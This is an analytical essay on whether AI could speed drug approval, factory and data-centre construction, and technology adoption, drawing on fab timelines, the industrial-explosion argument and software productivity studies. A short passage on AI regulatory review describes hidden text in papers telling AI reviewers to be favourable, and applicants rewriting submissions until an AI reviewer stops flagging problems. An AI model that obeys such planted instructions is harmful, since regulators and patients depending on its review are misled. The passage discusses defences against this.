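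Drug trials already work a bit like this, because each phase enrols more people than the last. The proof doesn't show how fast a regulator should raise the cap, and it assumes that firms want to go too fast. That assumption is reasonable for powerful AI but often wrong for products such as new antibiotics, where the public gains more than the company and the usual problem is too little development.

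### The cost of waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman find that a short delay does little harm, partly because the household in their model lives forever, but real patients can die while waiting for a drug. When the FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors in 1981, it estimated that drugs of this type could save 7,000 to 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors in some European countries had already been using them for years.

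Suppose that a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden effect that kills more people than it saves. One more year of testing would show which is true. If the drug is good, 10,000 people die because of the delay. The extra year is worth it only if a bad drug would have caused more than 190,000 additional deaths before anyone noticed (10,000 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05). That could happen if the harm takes decades to appear, like the cancers from DES, but is unlikely if doctors would spot it within months. For a drug that would save 100 lives a year, the threshold is 1,900 deaths.

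The right amount of delay varies widely from one technology to another. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat compared the harm from approving useless drugs with the harm from rejecting good ones, disease by disease. They found the 2.5% limit much too strict for deadly diseases without good treatments, such as pancreatic cancer, and too lenient for some milder ones.

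Regulators have a reason to err towards caution, because everyone can see the victims of a drug that should not have been approved, while nobody can name the people who would have lived if an effective drug had come a year earlier. If AI produces many more drugs that work, each year of unnecessary delay will lead to more deaths than it does now. That is probably the strongest reason to start reforming the procedures early, and to begin with those that delay approval without producing more evidence.

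### When the applicant and the reviewer use the same AI

A regulator might try to keep up by letting AI do most of the review, but the applicant will have used AI too, perhaps the same model. Press reports in 2025 said that the FDA had built its AI tool, Elsa, on Claude, the model that Novo Nordisk was using to draft its study reports.

If two reviewers each miss a share m of the flaws, and the correlation between their mistakes is c, then

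share that both miss = m² + c × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws and their misses are independent, 1% of flaws get past both. That share rises to 5.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if the correlation is 1, because the second reviewer then catches nothing the first missed.

Language models do make similar mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. People also make similar mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program and ran each version a million times. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.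 But a regulator's staff at least have different training and motives from the applicant's.

An applicant with access to the AI reviewer could also exploit it by testing and rewriting the application until it no longer flags problems. Some scientists have already tried a cruder method, hiding text in their papers that tells AI reviewers to be favourable. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 such papers.

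A regulator can reduce the risk by using a model that applicants can't use, and by having it recalculate the results from the raw data instead of judging the applicant's prose. To measure the risk directly, staff could plant known errors in old applications, let a typical company's AI correct what it finds, and count how many of the remaining errors the agency's own AI catches. In April, the FDA asked for comments on possible measures, including the agreement between AI-supported and traditional decisions. The test with planted errors is more informative than that measure, because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong.

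Trials in people give the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on either AI. Both models may make the same mistake about how a drug affects the liver, but that mistake won't change the results of a patient's blood test. It is therefore fairly safe to use an AI reviewer to check whether a company has reported its trial correctly, but much riskier to rely on one instead of running the trial.

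## How fast can factories, power supply and machines be built?

A company with an approved design still has to make the product. A factory needs a site, materials, specialised machines, a power supply and people to build and run it. Companies can arrange many of these at the same time, so the opening date depends on whichever comes last. If a battery factory has its building, workers and lithium after a year but has to wait four years for electricity, halving the other waits would not open it any sooner.

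Chip factories and AI data centres show how fast companies can build when they badly want to. Their owners have plenty of money, more customers than they can serve, and access to the best AI systems of 2026.

### How long a chip factory takes

The engineering company Exyte has worked on nearly 300 chip factories, or fabs. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives Exyte's estimates of how many months a new fab takes to build.

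| Region | Permits and design | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14–20 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 13 | 19 |

Construction starts at the lower end of the time range for permits and design, while engineers are still finishing the drawings. A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, 83,000 tons of steel and 5,600 miles of cable, according to Semiconductor Digest. It can house 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections for power, gases and other supplies. Taiwan builds fabs faster partly because permits come sooner and crews work around the clock. Its builders are also experienced enough to work from drawings with about half the usual detail.

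Installing the machines and checking that they work can take another year, as a researcher explained in Morning Brew's *The US wants to get better at manufacturing chips*. UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reports that by October 2026 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory and was moving machines in. TSMC expects volume production to begin there in the third quarter of 2027.

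A new fab then needs time to reach full output. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in 2026 that building a fab takes two to three years and ramping up production takes another one to two years, with "no shortcuts", according to SemiWiki. An advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps to make, over about three months, so engineers who change an early step may wait that long to see the effect on finished chips. AI could help them learn more from each batch, but they would still get only a few such cycles a year.

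Wei had a reason to play down how fast a rival could move, because he was answering a question about Terafab, a giant chip complex that Elon Musk plans to build in Texas. But an analyst in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) is even more pessimistic and expects Terafab to take five to ten years.

Exyte's figures may exaggerate Taiwan's lead. TrendForce cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. American fabs took an average of 736 days from groundbreaking to production, which matches Exyte's 24 months, but Taiwanese fabs took 654 days, or about 21 months, well above Exyte's 13. Some of the difference may come from where each source stops counting. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* counts Taiwan's 19 months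 to "handover", when the builder passes the fab to its owner, whereas Semiconductor Digest says the American 38 months run until production can start.

Suppose AI removed the wait for American permits and designs and let crews build as fast as Exyte says they do in Taiwan. The 38 months would shrink to 13, nearly three times faster. But if ramping up still took 18 months, the time to full output would fall from 56 months to 31, only 1.8 times faster. Some of the saving would depend on permit reform, since CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* describes fabs as particularly vulnerable to permitting delays.

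Strong demand has had a smaller effect. In January 2026 TSMC brought production at its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to late 2027 because American customers had asked it to hurry, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. The new date is still later than the 2026 start TSMC promised when it announced the fab in 2022.

### How long a data centre takes

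A data centre is much simpler than a fab. It is a large building full of finished chips, with equipment to power and cool them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks the largest ones using satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that American sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a capacity of one gigawatt, about as much power as a million homes use. Some of those times were forecasts, including the 12 months for Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Musk's company xAI.

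Smaller data center milestones take less time. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI needed six months to reach 200 megawatts in Memphis, while comparable projects by other companies took about 15 months. For a typical building, Epoch AI allows 150 days from finished roof to first operation for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. That leaves about ten of the 15 months for clearing the land and putting up the building.

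OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is part of Stargate, a $500 billion programme of seven American sites. Construction began in the second quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected that the site would reach its full capacity of 1.2 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, more than two years later.

These figures leave out the time companies spend finding a site, getting permits and applying for electricity before construction. They also leave out the years suppliers need to expand production of chips, memory and turbines. A developer can put up a building in months only if the factories that make its equipment already exist.

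### The shortages of 2026

The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that five technology companies now invest more, largely in data centres, than the world invests in oil and gas production. Yet the agency has barely changed its 2025 forecast of how much electricity data centres will use in 2030, because it expects shortages of equipment and power to limit their growth.

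Some of the waits are long. The figures below for turbines and memory chips come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings. The other two come from *How long does it take to power a data center*, an article in the trade magazine *Electrical Contractor*.

| What the developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Gas turbine, to generate electricity on site | 5 years |
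| Large transformer, to change the voltage | 2–4 years |
| High-end memory for AI chips | 1–2 years |
| Connection to the American grid | 4 years or more, up from 12–18 months in 2022 |

Production can be slow to respond to demand. Extra demand for turbines, for example, has so far raised prices and lengthened the queue far more than it has raised output. Orders for turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The American manufacturer GE Vernova has orders stretching into the 2030s. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* reports that its backlog of equipment orders grew 92% in a year, to $104 billion, while its revenue grew 18%. GE Vernova also expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

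Part of the reason is that manufacturers aren't confident the boom will last. *The IEA Weighs in* says manufacturers plan to expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones. Their caution is understandable, because a turbine factory that opens in 2030 needs customers through the 2030s. AI could help forecast demand, but it can't guarantee that demand will last.

TSMC has been bolder, raising its planned investment for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, from about $41 billion in 2025. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* puts the cost of one leading-edge fab at $25 billion to $35 billion. It also says that advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, is still among the biggest constraints on the supply of AI chips. Mujtaba's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* reports that Wei expected shortages to continue into 2027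 and beyond.

Developers can avoid the queue for a grid connection by burning gas on site, as at least three of the seven Stargate sites will, but they then have to queue for turbines. Across the industry, developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but are building only 5.6, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. Local decisions can also cause delays. Texas, which has three of the Stargate sites, paused data-centre connections in August 2026.

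Most of a five-year wait for a turbine is time in the queue rather than time spent building it. More factories would shorten these waits, but they would need machines and workers of their own. The case for a much faster expansion therefore depends on whether AI can multiply the number of factories and workers at the same time.

### The argument for an industrial explosion

Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, has argued that advanced AI could lead to an *industrial explosion*, a hypothesised period in which AI-run factories and robots build more factories and robots at an accelerating rate. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made the case in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), and Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss it in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

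Hadshar and Davidson describe a process that begins with AI directing human workers. A system that could see through a worker's camera and talk through an earpiece might guide a beginner through an electrician's job, and people whose office jobs AI had taken over could move to factories and building sites. They estimate that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the human workers, so the number of people would no longer limit output. Once robots could do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing, including making robots, the whole system could reproduce itself.

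The tenfold estimate seems high for construction. Exyte's comparison of Taiwan with the US suggests that experienced crews, faster permits and night shifts combine to make building a fab about twice as fast. AI might spread Taiwanese know-how everywhere, but most of the rest of a tenfold gain would have to come from better methods or many more workers.

Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for a self-reinforcing process is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that better software requires new ideas, which get harder to find, while a robot factory can double by making more of what it already makes. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts a century of technological progress in a decade, followed by explosive industrial expansion.

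### How long a thousandfold expansion would take

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a thousandfold expansion takes about ten times the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | World economy growing at 3% a year | About 230 years |
| 1 year | Hadshar and Davidson's estimate for robots and factories with today's physical technology | 10 years |
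| 1 month | Illustration | 10 months |
| 1 week | Case that Davidson and MacAskill discuss | 10 weeks |

Hadshar and Davidson's one-year estimate assumes that AI does all the thinking and robots do all the physical work. They think doubling times of days or weeks might eventually be possible with atomically precise manufacturing, which Drexler proposed. They call this speculative and base it on biology and on experience curves, which show costs falling as an industry makes more of a product.

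Learning from experience could shorten the time it takes for the number of robots to double. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take about four and a half years instead of ten, and the last takes only seven weeks. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because the number of robots would become infinite after five years. The formula can't be used to predict what will stop it or when.

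Construction time limits the doubling time as well. Suppose that each working factory makes enough equipment for m new factories a year, and that each new factory takes L years to build. The factories that open today were started L years ago, when there were fewer factories to supply them, so the growth rate g satisfies

g = m × e^(−g × L)

and the doubling time is 0.69/g. The table gives the results.

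| New factories supplied by each factory per year | No construction time | Six months | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months | 2 years |
| 10 | 25 days | 3 months | 10 months |

If factories take three years to build, making them ten times more productive only cuts the doubling time from two years to ten months. Doubling every month would require much shorter construction times as well as much more productive factories. A one-year doubling time is more plausible because it would require each factory to supply about one copy of itself a year and construction to take about six months. Companies have built data centres almost that quickly, but not chip fabs.

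### What biology proves about machines

A fruit fly population can double in days and some bacteria can double in 20 minutes, so physical laws allow something to gather energy and materials and copy itself very quickly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that fruit flies prove this, but calls the analogy weak evidence on its own, because people can always argue for a different comparison.

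There are good reasons to doubt that factories could multiply as fast as flies. A fly eats food that other organisms have already made, consists mostly of a few common elements and grows at room temperature. Factories need steel, which melts at about 1,500°C, and chips, which require extremely pure silicon and dozens of other materials. Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a fairer comparison because it lives on light, air, water and dissolved minerals. It can double in about two days. Even so, duckweed only has to make more duckweed, while a self-reproducing industry would have to make everything it uses, from ball bearings to the machines that print patterns on chips.

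Drexler's proposed machines would be closer to living things because they would build with molecules. The biological evidence supports the idea that such machines could copy themselves quickly. It doesn't show that anyone can design one soon, and it is even weaker evidence about robots made of steel and silicon.

Past industrial booms are more relevant. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, which is one doubling a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. So people have achieved doubling times of about a year without a robot workforce. But in both cases one industry grew quickly by taking workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which is impossible when the whole economy has to double.

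### Inputs that are hard to multiply

Mines that opened in the early 2020s took almost 18 years on average to go from discovery to production, according to S&P Global, a data company. Exploration, permits and financing took up much of that time, so AI and political reform might greatly shorten the process. But robots would still have to dig up the ore, and each ton of metal takes more digging as the best deposits run out.

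Some machines come from very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Morning Brew reports that its customers have to plan generations of technology ahead when they order. ASML relies on specialised suppliers, such as the company that polishes its mirrors, and each would have to expand too. Human expertise is an important part of that bottleneck. AI has an advantage here because training another optical engineer takes years, whereas once one robot has learned a skill, its owner can copy the software to a million others.

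Energy sets a firmer limit. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power (20 trillion watts), and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. A thousandfold increase in energy use would take about 12% of that sunlight. If the energy came from nuclear fusion instead, the waste heat would be about 40 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly ten times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. An industry that grew a thousandfold would therefore severely heat the planet unless it became much more efficient or moved partly into space.

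None of this prevents the first doublings in robot production, because it is starting from a small base. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Ten doublings would raise annual production to about 13 million, a seventh of the number of motor vehicles the world makes each year. Carmakers and their suppliers already make motors, batteries and metal parts on that scale. A thousandfold increase in humanoid robot production is therefore much more plausible in the next decade or two than a thousandfold increase in the whole economy.

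### Where robotics stands

The argument depends on robots that can replace human workers in almost every physical job, and no such robots exist yet. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than the year before. At that rate the number would double every eight years. Most of these machines repeat a task such as welding or lifting at a fixed station designed around them.

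Newer robots are more flexible. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina over several months. Figure was describing its own product, and the robots did one well-defined job. Construction is harder for robots because the site changes every day and a mistake may stay hidden behind a wall. Even the automated laboratory that tested GPT-5's protein recipes needed people for routine tasks.

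As of late 2026, no company has publicly shown robots building and running a whole factory without human workers. Even if today's humanoids had the necessary skills, there would be too few of them. Working 20 hours a day at half human speed, almost 10,000 humanoids would need a year to do the 35 million hours of work in one fab. That is about three quarters of all the humanoids shipped in 2025.

Robotics could improve quickly because better AI addresses its main weakness, deciding what to do in unfamiliar situations. Hands, batteries and durability also matter, and engineers learn how machines wear by running them. The current state of robotics is a good reason to doubt that an industrial explosion will begin in the next year or two, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen ten years after someone built a robot that could do most physical work.

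### Studying particular technologies

Epoch AI's essay argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but much less about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who argues that a fast-evolving AI civilisation would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI thinks AI research could plausibly accelerate very quickly, but doubts that a shortage of skilled workers would be the only remaining obstacle to those technologies.

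It proposes that researchers choose one precisely defined technology, state how many AI systems there are and what equipment they control, and then estimate the time and resources needed. They could repeat the calculation with different assumptions, such as AI that works a hundred times faster, to see which ones matter. This is Drexler's exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. Forecasts of economic growth are a poor substitute for these estimates, since we can't tell from a predicted hundredfold rise in output whether anyone will be able to upload a brain or build a nanofactory.

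Epoch AI defends such studies against the objection that the future is too uncertain by citing past successes. For example, the writer Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communication satellites about 19 years before it became practical. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful cases and that a list of failures might look much worse. It also responds to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, saying that researchers can first study AI at the level of top human experts. If a billion expert-level systems could develop a technology within a few years, more intelligent ones could too. If they couldn't, a smarter system still might, because it might find a route that the experts missed.

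The only public example Epoch AI could find is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour. He estimated that it could double in a matter of weeks. Today's panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them, so a solar industry that powered its own growth with them would need at least eight months to double. To double in four weeks, it would need panels that recover that energy in about six weeks. Binder's estimate therefore depends on a design that takes far less energy to make, and someone would have to build and test that design to confirm it.

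His result also depends heavily on the technology he chose. It suggests that energy need not limit growth for long if robots are plentiful, but it assumes that they are. A similar study of robots would have to include their motors, batteries and chips, and the time needed to build the factories for each. If a new chip factory still took three years to build, existing ones could supply the early robots, but chip production might later limit growth even if solar power doubled every month.

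## Would firms and the public take up tested technologies sooner?

A tested and approved product changes little until people use it. In the cases that Gross and colleagues studied, reaching that point took a median of 18 years from market introduction. AI could shorten this period by helping buyers choose new products, install them and reorganise their work around them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI itself to spread about as slowly as earlier technologies did. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, forecasts that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast AI research progresses. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but gave people time to adjust. They present this as the median outcome and admit that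 they can't be certain.

### Four processes with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention (new AI methods, such as large language models), innovation (products built with those methods), adoption by individual users, and diffusion through society. A breakthrough in methods can come suddenly, but it affects the economy only after the other three stages follow. Those three stages also depend on one another, because developers improve a product by watching people use it. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game harms nobody. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers could expand the driving in each round only as far as was safe.

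Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep spreading slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complicated models can fail in ways their developers don't notice. A sepsis detection tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

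The Epic case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about hidden errors better than their point about speed, because hundreds of American hospitals were using the tool before outside researchers published those results. Doctors have also taken up AI quickly for less dangerous work. In American Medical Association surveys, the share using some form of AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, largely for paperwork and summaries. The slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor describe probably applies more to particular decisions, such as whom to treat, than to whole professions.

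Outside such decisions, they think the main limit is how fast organisations can change. Much of what a firm knows is in its employees' heads, so an AI can't learn it from documents. Firms may refuse to share their data, leaving each to work out separately how to use the technology. Employees also need time to change their habits and learn which mistakes to watch for.

### The electrification of factories

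A historical example of slow adoption comes from the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first permanent American power station in New York in 1882. By 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the power station opened.

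In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines below. The machines had to stand near a shaft, and the engine had to turn all the shafts even if only a few machines were working. Early adopters often replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved little. Later, engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings and switch them off separately. They also had to train workers differently and give them more responsibility.

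The case shows that a technology can work well for decades before its users find the best way to organise around it. But part of the delay came from old multi-storey factories that were still usable and from electricity prices that fell only gradually. It is hard to say how many of the 40 years better advice could have saved. An AI might have proposed the single-storey layout in 1885, but the owner of a sound building would still have had a good reason to wait.

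### One company that tried to double its output

Software is a better test of how quickly organisations can change, because a programmer needs no new building and can send a finished program to millions of people within hours. Developers were also among the first to use AI heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that its engineers should double their output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check and merge into the product.

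The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the tenth month, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. The company's measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31. Output changed little when the target was announced. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more.

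The gain in requests probably didn't come from developers splitting one job into several, because the median request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The number of requests grew much faster than the number of people available to check them. Total requests rose 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company increasingly relied on AI to check code that AI had written:

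| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

AI-written requests took about 20% longer to merge than comparable ones once a person had started reviewing them. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, which suggests that quality did not fall sharply. But this measure misses faults that appear months later and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

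The same thing happens outside companies. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of merged code changes that people wrote with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected something like this. They argue that if a person must approve everything an AI does, either the person will start approving things without checking them or the firm will lose to a less careful rival.

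He and colleagues compared each developer before and after starting to use AI, and used developers whose AI use had not changed to account for other changes that month. Their main estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold increase, well below the raw doubling. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so developers who were about to become more productive may have chosen to use them more. The company also paid for unlimited use and wanted the experiment to succeed, so the result is closer to an upper limit than an average.

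Ten months is very fast compared with electrification, even if AI caused only part of the increase. But adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections the company had started since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. Old code may limit the gains from AI much as multi-storey factories limited the gains from electricity.

### From more code to more users

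A company can merge twice as many code changes without its customers noticing, so *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures output at several stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

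| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review the code and decide what to release. They use the pattern for the earliest tools to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. This corresponds to a θ of −3 in Jones's formula, a tighter bottleneck than his own estimate of −1. At that value, an infinite gain on one of two equal tasks would raise output by only 26%. Demirer and colleagues describe their model as highly stylised, so the exact number matters less than the large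 gap between the growth in coding activity and the growth in releases.

Apple's app store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were flat, and downloads of new extensions for the Chrome browser fell.

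This is the most direct evidence here about adoption, because the products were finished and available, and people did not use more of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may have had no time to look for good ones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. Three months is also a short time for an app to attract users, and the data leave out the software that companies build for themselves, where AI may be most useful. The summary from MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, also stresses that downloads did not rise.

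The developers in this study chose when to adopt AI, perhaps because a busy project was starting. Matching them with people who had been equally active over the previous 12 weeks reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, as random assignment would. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials in which companies gave a random subset of 4,867 developers an early code-completion tool, and found that it raised completed tasks by 26%. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 6% to 46%, and the tool was out of date by the time anyone had analysed the trials. Researchers measuring the effect of AI at work often have to choose between a well-controlled comparison of old tools and a less certain one of new tools.

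### Half a million lines in 11 days

The rewrite of Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, went much faster than these averages. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. He supervised about 64 copies of the model at a time. Some wrote code, and others saw only the changes and had to find reasons they were wrong. The job took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computing. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

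Most of the 11 days went on making the program work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents produced the first complete translation in about two days, but none of it compiled. Bun already had a very thorough set of tests, written in a third language, which made over a million checks of the program's behaviour, so the agents could keep correcting the new version until it passed them all. Sumner later found 19 faults that the tests had missed.

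He merged the new code on 14 May 2026. The stable release for ordinary users, version 1.4, came 14 weeks later, on 20 August (Bun, 2026). If a human team had needed the same 14 weeks after its year of work, the whole project would have taken about 66 weeks instead of 16. The whole project was therefore roughly four times faster, although the translation itself was more than 30 times faster. Some of the 14 weeks went into unrelated features, so checking the translation may not have needed all of them.

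Some users had the new code earlier. In July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was already running on it across millions of devices. Anthropic owns both products, so it didn't have to persuade customers to switch. Users didn't have to change anything, and most probably never noticed.

The Bun rewrite is a single success, reported by an employee of the company that sells the model, and no human team did the same work for comparison, so it can't show what typical projects gain. But it does show that AI can shorten a very large job when the goal is exact, the tests already exist and the new product can directly replace the old one. Sumner also says his team would never have attempted the rewrite without AI, a benefit that the averages don't capture.

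### How fast AI itself has spread

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It reported 100 million weekly users a year later and more than 900 million in February 2026, one of the fastest rises of any product. The US Census Bureau's regular surveys of firms' AI use and the consultancy McKinsey's surveys of managers around the world show much slower change. The table also includes figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite from a study of American adults.

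| Measure | Figure | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, worldwide | Over 900 million (February 2026) | Using it at least once in a week |
| American adults using generative AI | 40% (August 2024) | Any use |
| American working hours that involve generative AI | 0.5–3.5% (August 2024) | Time spent using it |
| American firms using AI | About 18% (end of 2025) | Use in any business function in the past two weeks |
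| Organisations reporting an effect on profit | 39% (mid-2025) | Any effect on operating profit, however small |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week counts as a user, just like someone who works with it all day, so 40% of adults could use generative AI while it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. The Census Bureau gives every firm equal weight, and most American firms have fewer than five employees, so its figure mainly reflects very small firms. The survey's wording also affects the result. When it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, the figure was about 10%.

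McKinsey's figure is higher than the Census Bureau's partly because many of its respondents work for very large companies. Profit is also an odd measure of a technology's usefulness. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs by 10%, competition may push prices down by about as much, so customers benefit and profits stay the same. Flat profits are therefore weak evidence that AI is failing, and a large number of weekly users is no better as evidence that work has changed.

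Narayanan and Kapoor use the same distinction to question whether technology now spreads faster. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% within three. But a computer cost thousands of dollars and its owner probably used it for hours, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. They are right that the comparison is unfair, but their figure for hours of use is over two years old and predates agents that can do long tasks. Developers have adopted AI much more deeply, with over 70% saying they used it every day in a 2026 survey cited by He et al.

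### When the public can refuse

Members of the public can also turn down a product that is free, tested and easy to get. Supply limited COVID-19 vaccination in the US at first, but about half of Americans had received at least one dose within six months of the first authorisation. Reaching 81% took almost two more years, and for most of that time the limit was people's willingness, since any adult could get a dose at a pharmacy.

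AI might help by answering people's questions patiently and in their own language. It could just as easily produce persuasive arguments against a vaccine. People may also trust a product less if they know that AI designed it and that no person fully understands how it works. Drugs for serious illnesses will probably catch on faster, since patients want them and doctors can recommend them. But a household has little reason to replace a working boiler just because a better one exists.

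### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that AI as able as a human worker would spread much faster than past technologies. A new employee needs months to learn how a company works, but an AI could read the company's files and messages in minutes, and all its copies could use what one copy learned. Hiring people is also risky because an employer can't be sure how good a candidate is, while every copy of a tested model has the same abilities. Patel concludes that firms have been slow to use AI mainly because it still lacks important abilities.

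This is a serious objection to the analogy with electricity, because a motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the files don't contain the unwritten knowledge, and that an AI would have to pick it up by working there, as people do. But it could learn from a thousand conversations at once, so in an office the months might shrink to days. They would shrink less in a hospital, where the AI might have to see how patients fare before it knew whether a new procedure was better. The data from the company that He and colleagues studied don't resolve this, because its developers gained experience while the models improved, and the effects of the two can't be separated.

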